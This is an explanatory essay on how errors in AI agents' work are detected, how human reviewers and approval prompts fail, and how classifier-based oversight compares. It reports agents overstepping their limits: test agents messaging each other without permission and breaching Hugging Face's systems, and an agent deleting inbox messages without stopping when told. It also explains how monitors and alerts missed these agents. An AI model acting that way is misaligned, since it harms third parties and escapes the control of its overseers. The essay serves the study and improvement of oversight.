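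Small mistakes can matter as much as statistical choices. In an earlier study by the same group, a program sorted changes by keywords, including "auth" for preventive maintenance. In one version of the analysis, it also matched the "auth" in "Co-authored-by", the line that agents add to their commits. This raised the apparent share of preventive changes to agent code to 29.7%, compared with 18.8% for human code.

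Even the labels "agent" and "human" are incomplete. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several kinds of evidence to identify 850,157 commits by the coding agent Claude Code. Searching for its account name alone would have found only 3.3% of them. If a study counts unmarked agent code as human, the two groups will look more alike than they are.

All of these comparisons rely on fixes, reverts and bug links, which record only the errors that people have found. Suppose two teams each merge 100 errors. If one team finds and fixes 50 within a month and the other 25, the first will show twice as many fixes even though its code was no worse. A low rate of later fixes can therefore mean good work or poor detection, and these studies cannot fully separate the two.

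### Who saw what before OpenAI made the connection

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below make it possible to follow the warning signs through the organization. They come from OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June 27 alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

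| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message for other agents, which it was not supposed to do | None |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages, and agents using the internet without permission | The significance does not reach the people who later lead the security response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents | On-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
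| July 4–5 | Agent activity causes an outage of an internal service | The security team opens an incident and later rebuilds the service, and testing resumes |
| July 10–12 | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's systems | None |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports a breach | OpenAI has not yet linked it to its own agents |
| July 19 | Another alert flags unusual activity | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the tests |
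| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the breach | It notifies Hugging Face and discloses its involvement the next day |

A team saw signs of the problem about two weeks after the first unauthorized message. An alert reached on-call staff 46 days after that message, the security team opened an incident after 54 days, and it took 69 days to connect the agents with the harm to Hugging Face. Which of these figures counts as the detection latency depends on whether the team that saw the signs in May understood them and had the authority to stop the tests. By June 27 the information had reached people with that authority, and the remaining delay came from how they judged it.

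The delay was shorter for the breach itself. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, and OpenAI discovered its connection to the breach nine days later. Hugging Face had already reported the breach publicly, and it also helped OpenAI make the connection. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials after its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

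OpenAI tested its current monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out as they work, on records of the incident. It concluded that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if they had been running on these tests. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. It also covers only the alert, not whether the test would have been stopped, and the test had continued after an alert on June 27.

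A new rule addresses that decision. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the responders had traced the alert to real agent activity, so the rule would have called for a pause if the alert had counted as severe enough.

OpenAI eventually wants its monitoring systems to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. After the June 27 alert, 22 days passed before OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19. If the system had classed that alert as severe, an automatic shutdown would not have depended on the on-call staff's judgment. It would also avoid the delay of minutes while a person responds, when agents can do a great deal.

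### What a sound measurement records

Measuring how long a mistake lasted first requires knowing when it was introduced. In code, the version history shows who last changed each line, but that change may only have moved or reformatted the line. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab cite tests in which tracing whole lines identified the commit that introduced a piece of code in 75% to 91% of cases, while tracing smaller units, such as single names and symbols, did so in at least 94.5%. For an agent's work, the log can show the exact step where the mistake was made, although people often disagree about which step was decisive.

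An organization should record the date it discovers an error separately from the date it fixes it. In the gym example, the fix came a day after the discovery, so measuring latency from the version history would overstate it by one day. The gap can be much larger when a team postpones the fix. The organization should also record when the first sign of the error appeared, when it reached someone with authority, and when that person understood it. OpenAI's account is useful because it gives several of these dates, and each one suggests a different remedy.

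Wu argues that every incident report should state how long the problem went unnoticed and who noticed it. Without knowing who noticed it, a team can't tell whether its tests or its users are catching the mistakes. A drop in the average time to discovery might come from better checks, or from one diligent reader, in which case it could reverse when that reader is away.

The hardest part of measuring how long mistakes last is accounting for the errors nobody has found yet. Suppose errors enter a system at a steady rate, people have the same chance of finding each one on any day, and discovery takes 60 days on average. A 60-day study that lists the errors that entered and were found in that time will include only about 37% of those that entered, and people will have taken about 17 days on average to find them. Each recorded time is correct, but the study understates the average by a factor of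 more than three because the slow discoveries have not happened yet.

Statisticians call this *right-censoring*, which means that observation of some items ends before the event occurs. The usual remedy is to keep those items in the calculation. In this example, that means adding up the days each error was under observation, found or not, and dividing by the number found, which again gives 60 days. Studies of code survival can use such methods because they have a complete list of lines, including unchanged ones, but no such list exists for unnoticed errors.

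Auditing work that people have already accepted gives a partial list of its mistakes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that coding agents claimed would make software faster, and nine showed no significant gain or made the software slower. Reviewers had rarely asked for evidence about the change itself. If nobody had questioned one of the nine before the audit, a count of reverts or later fixes would miss it, and the mistake had lasted at least from merge to audit. Thirty changes of one kind are too few to give a general rate, but a team could check a random sample of its own accepted work every month in the same way. Planting known errors gives a complete list and the exact starting point of each error, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

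## Why people approve faulty work

People had accepted all nine of those changes before the audit. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists began studying why people approve a machine's faulty work, first in factories and cockpits. They found that people look less closely at a machine that usually works. In newer experiments with coding agents, people also missed errors while actively checking, because many of their checks could not have revealed them.

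### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to the operators of an industrial plant when a computer takes over most of their work. Designers automate whatever they can, and the operators do the remaining tasks and monitor the computer. Monitoring is hard because the computer was installed to make decisions better than the operators can. If it also makes them faster and weighs more factors, the operators can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. A programmer who receives 2,000 lines of code from an agent after ten minutes is in much the same position.

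Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Operators traditionally had to write down readings to stay attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

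Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who steps in only when an alarm sounds doesn't have that knowledge, and their skills may also have faded from disuse. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

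She also warned that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is too late to correct, and advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The backup routine in Wu's assistant broke this rule by printing leftover headings as if they were a finished review.

### How a reliable aid changes attention

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people perform worse. When people only had to monitor an automated system, they detected its failures very efficiently, no matter how its reliability varied. They performed worse when they had other work to do at the same time.

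That condition describes most delegated work, since people use agents partly to free themselves for other things. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues about scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Experts are susceptible as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome complacency.

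*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

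Students with the aid failed to respond to 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these failures *omission errors*. Students with the aid also made *commission errors*, following wrong instructions in 3.92 of six cases even though the gauges or map contradicted them. They made these errors despite underestimating the aid. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Doubting a machine in general therefore does not ensure that people check it at the right moment. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for these tasks made more errors of both kinds.

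Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 without it. Based on Skitka's figures, the aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If people had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong about a fifth of the time. This calculation counts all events equally, but in real work one missed warning may matter more than many routine successes.

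### When errors become rare

A reviewer of finished work has an advantage over someone watching a gauge, because the reviewer can look at the work for as long as they want. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes watching for brief signals from examining still images, as radiologists and airport screeners do. Even in still images, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in 2005, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

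The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* notes that searchers miss many targets because they never look at them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also affected.

These figures come from searches for visible objects, so they may not apply to code. Suppose they do, and a team reviews 1,000 changes. If half the changes are faulty and reviewers miss 7% of those, 35 faulty changes get through. With a much better agent, only 1% are faulty and reviewers miss 30% of those, so three get through. Reviewers miss a larger share of the better agent's errors, but less than a tenth as many faulty changes get through.

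The number of missed errors is the number of errors multiplied by the share that reviewers miss, and that share can't exceed 100%. If reviewers already miss 30%, their miss rate can rise at most 3.3-fold. So if the agent's error rate falls by a larger factor and the amount of work stays the same, reviewers will miss fewer errors in total, however complacent they become.

A smaller improvement in the agent can lead people to approve more faulty work. If the share of faulty changes falls from 2% to 1.5% but reviewers miss 45% of them instead of 30%, the number approved rises from 6 to 6.75 per 1,000 changes. People may also delegate more to a better agent. If 1% of its changes are faulty and reviewers miss 30% of those, they would approve 36 faulty changes out of 12,000, about as many as they approved out of 1,000 from the bad agent.

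The remaining errors also last longer. In the earlier model of regular checks, with one check a day, raising the miss rate from 7% to 30% increases the average delay before discovery from about 0.6 to 0.9 days. This justifies improving how people review a reliable agent's work, but not choosing a less reliable agent.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed most of the silent errors even though errors were common. Each of 36 participants did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, silently wrong for another and visibly wrong for the third. Silently wrong code passed the automatic checks, while visibly wrong code failed them and came with a comment exposing the problem. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality,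 and they could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The study gives no comparable rate for visible defects because participants could not hand over a task until the checks passed. They therefore had to deal with a visible defect before finishing, but could choose whether to investigate a silent one.

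The results varied greatly from one silent defect to another:

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Dropped members who attended several classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed status instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
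| Waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. They rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they failed to resolve the silent defect. Average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09, after participants saw their first results.

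Participants judged their own thoroughness somewhat better. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they resolved. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. A team might therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked a change more or less carefully than usual, rather than how confident they are.

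Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone into correcting the defect. On the tasks where they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing, 62% compared with 43%, which is consistent with stopping to read and think. But time alone was not enough, since almost nobody resolved the defect in the class-times task, even though people spent longer on it than on the billing task.

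More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where checking failed in the 71 silent-defect tasks. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of them, but in 23 their checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In another 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They did not understand that evidence in five tasks. They recognized the defect in the other 30 and resolved it in 26 of those. Participants resolved two more defects without a targeted test.

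In about half of the tasks, the participant never produced any output that could expose the defect, so repeating a generic check would not have helped. In the visual-search experiments, by contrast, people would often have found the target by looking for longer. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether capital letters mattered, tried a case that did, and saw it fail.

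A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came between them, participants resolved the defect in one of 11 (9.1%). The second figure comes from only six people, and one more success would have doubled it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. Overall, participants resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after. If the effect is real, it offers little protection with a reliable agent, whose silent errors will usually follow a series of successes.

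The tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the defects. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and that they would check more in important work. But two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, which gave participants far more reason to be suspicious than a mostly reliable agent would.

### Shortcuts in everyday work

Experienced developers describe similar habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The researchers worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They concentrated on preparing the task and reviewing the result. To prepare, they wrote instructions, planned with the agent and split the work into small pieces.

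When developers reviewed the agent's work, many took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent where their own knowledge was weakest. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, found that the code "looked legit", and released it.

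Each shortcut saves time and often gives the right answer, but a reviewer could use all of them and still miss the refund defect. The plan could list "handle refunds", the tests would pass, and nothing in the function's name would look wrong. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. That helps only if the agents don't misread the task in the same way.

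One developer, by contrast, read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on the developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others said this care meant extra work, because after each correction they felt they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

The interviews describe how people say they work but don't measure how many errors they miss. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to manage without watching them work. Someone who delegates a task that takes several days has more to review and remembers less of how the work developed.

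### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps. The agent produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can review them, so people fall back on quick judgments and pay less attention to what they approve. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. Developers also use human feedback to train models, so poor supervision may shape future agents.

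Mitchell and colleagues put much of the responsibility on developers, who design agents to show the agents' own processing instead of what a supervisor needs to know. They want agents to pause at chosen points and help people regain an overview of the work. They also want employers to rotate supervisors and help them keep their skills.

The evidence for the short-term part of this argument is good. Skitka's students missed events they would probably have noticed without the aid, and the developers in the interviews relied on quick judgments. The evidence for long-term decline is less direct, and some of it comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a language model. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated tasks to AI were no worse at resolving silent defects than people who seldom did. That comparison involved only 36 people on one occasion,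 so it can't show what years of delegation would do to the same person.

Their finding about programming skill supports one step in the argument. If skilled programmers catch more silent defects, and delegation erodes skill, people should eventually catch fewer of them. One person they interviewed already described their coding skills as "getting rusty". But even if people become worse supervisors, the delegated work may contain fewer errors overall. Skitka's students missed more of the aid's failures but still made more correct responses.

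### What helps, and what it costs

Telling people to check does little to reduce errors. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the simulated flights, either alone or in pairs. Some were told they must verify every instruction from the aid, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Adding a second crew member didn't help either, although that person also had multiplication problems to solve.

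Explaining omission and commission errors beforehand reduced only commission errors. Students who received this training followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, since the training only partly reduced it. The training probably helped with wrong instructions because they gave students something to check, while missing announcements did not. Delegated work most needs help with silent errors, but these are more like missing announcements, so this kind of training may help with them least.

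Remedies for missing rare targets have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was adding short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also raised false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* names two later remedies in its title, but the second requires giving people incorrect information about their performance.

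A team could imitate the periods of frequent targets by planting known defects in the changes that reviewers see and telling them afterward which ones they missed. Reviewers might then also raise more false alarms, which take time to investigate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and planting defects halves the miss rate from 30% to 15% but raises the share of sound changes that reviewers wrongly question from 2% to 5%. Reviewers would catch 1.5 more real errors and investigate about 30 more sound changes. The extra work might be worthwhile for changes to payments, but not for changes to a button's color.

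Planted cases may also add little to a second review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve cancer detection beyond what double screening achieved. Bainbridge objected that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone deliberately made it fail more often. Telling reviewers which defects the team planted might reduce that risk.

Feedback on real performance looks more promising. After participants in the coding experiment saw their first results, they were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks worked better. They recognized the defect in 54.3% of silent-defect tasks, up from 30.6%. But everyone received feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", and such suspicion may not last in ordinary work.

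Another approach is to use *cognitive forcing functions*, which are designs that make people think about the problem before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that these can reduce overreliance on AI in decision-making. In the billing task, for example, the software could hide the agent's result until the reviewer has entered the correct total for a member who pays $60 and gets $60 back. The reviewer would then produce the evidence that many participants never generated. A compulsory pause would not produce that evidence, and slower responses alone did not help in the visual-search experiments.

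Forced reflection takes the reviewer time on every change, including the correct ones. If entering a prediction takes two minutes, a team that reviews 1,000 changes spends about 33 hours on predictions, and perhaps only ten of the changes are faulty. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Forced reflection therefore makes most sense where an error would do serious harm and automatic checks cover little of the work.

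Someone also has to choose the right question. If the form asked for the total after a cancelled charge, the reviewer would think carefully about the wrong risk. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should show what passing checks establish and highlight the requirements those checks leave untested, although the researchers did not test this idea. For the gym's billing function, the most useful message beside the passing result might be "no test includes a refund".

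## Asking a person to approve each action

An approval prompt holds back one action until a person answers, so a refused action does no damage. A reviewer who reads finished work can find a mistake only after the agent has made it. If the person approves a bad action, no second prompt follows, and the error stays until a later check finds it. The value of prompts therefore depends on how often people refuse bad actions.

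### What the person sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). The software enforces this pause, which makes it more dependable than an instruction to the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

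Many approval prompts give the person too little information to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask only whether to allow the action, and most show the raw command on a single line. Programmers can often judge such a line, but other people typically can't. Even a short command's effects may not be clear from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the study examined, and automatic approval in 80.

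Even when a command's effects are clear, the person approving it can tell little about whether the whole task is going wrong. The agent that misunderstood the refund rule when it wrote the gym's billing function might ask to open the existing code, edit one file and run the tests. It would make the same requests if it had understood the rule. Only the content of the edit would differ, and the approver would have to spot the wrong line, as a later reviewer would.

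Prompts work better for errors that lie in a single action. The agent in the simulated company renamed its own account "Alex Turner", and a prompt before that action would have shown a person the mistake. But a person approving every action would have had to spot it among nearly a hundred actions.

Developers step in more often to correct the direction of an agent's work than to stop dangerous commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked it to. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

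### How people answer prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the figure at 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. The figure for plans shows that users do push back on some requests, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with and is easy to change before the work starts.

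Developers' own accounts are better evidence of carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

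Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its approval requests carefully. Among those who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to examine requests less closely, so approval requests may get the least attention from the people who delegate the most.

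Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

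The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated classifier, described below, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier stopped alone.

People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Research on vigilance and rare targets would predict this decline. Some of it may be a selection effect, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

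*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that designers should treat a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, because sending a person too many decisions can reduce safety. Anthropic's figures suggest that fewer prompts would help but not be enough. Suppose a filter removed nine out of ten harmless prompts, so that a dangerous command arrived as the sixth prompt instead of the sixtieth. If the testers' rates applied, the chance of refusal would rise from about 5% to about 17%, so about five out of six dangerous commands would still get through.

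### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's replacement is *auto mode*, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules, but the software ignores broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
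2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because people can review them later through version control.
3. A second model, the classifier, judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into approving something.
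4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again with more reasoning, which clears most false alarms.
5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the person. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the run ends.

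The second look reduces false blocks but lets through more actions that should be stopped. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, it cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. At that rate, a run with 500 such actions would have about two false blocks, each usually requiring one retry by the agent. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the second look raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

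In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR", for example, has not asked the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. A person at an approval prompt also has to judge consent by comparing the action with the request, often many steps after making it.

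### How far the comparison reaches

Anthropic was testing its own product, which auto mode makes more useful for long unattended runs. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. They might have been more careful at work, but knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful than usual. These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate for any particular team. They are less likely to reverse the result, because people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier.

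Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Serious harm means harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database.

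This evidence comes from real work, but users chose which mode to use, and they may have chosen differently for different kinds of task. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even with no reduction in harm. For example, 24 harmful sessions are 6.3% of 381 flagged sessions but would be 2.4% of 1,000.

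Human approval did much better in an independent experiment. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as purchases and messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve each action stopped about 60% of these seven, while automated review stopped about 54%.

| Actions that should not go ahead | Stopped by people | Stopped by automated review |
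|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, 1,053 testers) | 13.6% | 89% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted (Anthropic, 52 actions) | Not measured | 83% |
| Everyday actions beyond the request (Yan, 113 participants) | About 60% | About 54% |

Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Yan's participants had practiced on eight examples and faced only 18 prompts, which described the actions in plain language. More than a third of those prompts should have been refused. The table shows that neither 13.6% nor 89% is a fixed property of people or classifiers, but it can't show how much harder one set of actions was to judge, because the two experiments used different automated reviewers.

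Both experiments tested actions that someone could label in advance as dangerous or outside the request. A subtly wrong result is harder to define. Auto mode would allow the gym's faulty billing function at the second step, without the classifier examining it, because it is an ordinary edit inside the project. A person clicking through prompts would probably approve it too. Auto mode may reduce the damage that agents do while they work, but the 89% figure doesn't measure how soon anyone would notice a misread rule.

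Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with its test, which measured how people answer one prompt in a long series. Someone who knows a system and is examining one important change has more time and more reason to look carefully.

### Asking at chosen moments

A person can check the agent's work at intervals instead of approving every action. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of these checks as a scheduling problem. Confirming every step is tedious, but if people check only at the end, one early error can force the agent to start again.

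To estimate roughly how much the timing can matter, suppose a task has 100 steps, each step takes the agent 20 seconds, and each check takes the person 20 seconds. Suppose also that the agent makes an error once every 200 steps on average and has to redo everything from that point.

| When the person checks | Average time spent on checking and redoing |
|---|---|
| After every step | About 33 minutes |
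| After every 20 steps | A little over 3 minutes |
| Only at the end | About 7.5 minutes |

The calculation assumes that each check reveals any error made so far. For silent errors that is far too optimistic.

Developers seem to like the middle option. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports that 81% of the 48 participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues preferred checks during the task. In *Hedwig*'s own survey of 21 software engineers, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something was risky or unexpected. The engineers' most common worry, shared by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review.

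Hedwig is a prototype coding agent that varies supervision with risk. It first applies fixed rules, such as a ban on changing a particular folder. A small statistical model then scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change and how the developer answered similar requests before. In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a short summary for the developer to inspect after the run, and those below 0.20 waited for approval. The developer can't stop actions in the middle group in advance, but is interrupted less often and still knows which ones to check.

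Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. Another model judged that a cautious developer would want to approve four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code asked about only two, despite written instructions to ask before such changes. For a permissive developer, the judge considered no questions necessary, but Hedwig still asked four. Each version ran once, and the developers' past decisions were simulated, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not that it helps people catch errors.

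Learning from past approvals also risks treating reflexive approval as a wish for fewer interruptions. Hedwig infers that a developer wants fewer interruptions once they have approved at least 90% of actions. A developer who approved 97% of actions, as Claude Code users do, would pass that threshold even if many of the approvals were reflexive. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. It might be better to track whether approved actions later turned out to be mistakes, although that record would also miss errors that nobody noticed.

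Asking people to set the rules themselves did not solve the problem in Yan's experiment. One group decided in advance whether the agent was always allowed, never allowed, or required to ask before it spent money, sent or published information, deleted something, or read private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They faced about 11 prompts instead of 18 but were no more careful. They stopped only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, and people had approved 133 of the 148 that got through.

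Asking only before risky actions also misses errors that involve no risky action. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied 12 people using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lets people edit its plan and asks for approval before irreversible steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The result was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. Miscalculating the saving is not an irreversible step, so a rule that requires approval only for such steps would not prompt anyone to check it.

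Checking the plan first can prevent some of these errors. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants working on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not help people intervene to the same degree once such an action became visible. This fits the point in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later action. For example, a plan that includes "ask Alex Turner" would look fine even if the agent later sent the message to somebody else.

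Chen and colleagues also found that people's interventions depended on whether they could recognize when a risky moment needed their judgment. For the renamed account, a useful prompt would show the original request beside the proposed change and point out that the request mentions no changes to accounts. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also show whether an action is reversible, and that people be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If the person could only refuse the renaming, the agent might create a new account called "Alex Turner" instead.

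## Agents that ask questions and flag doubt

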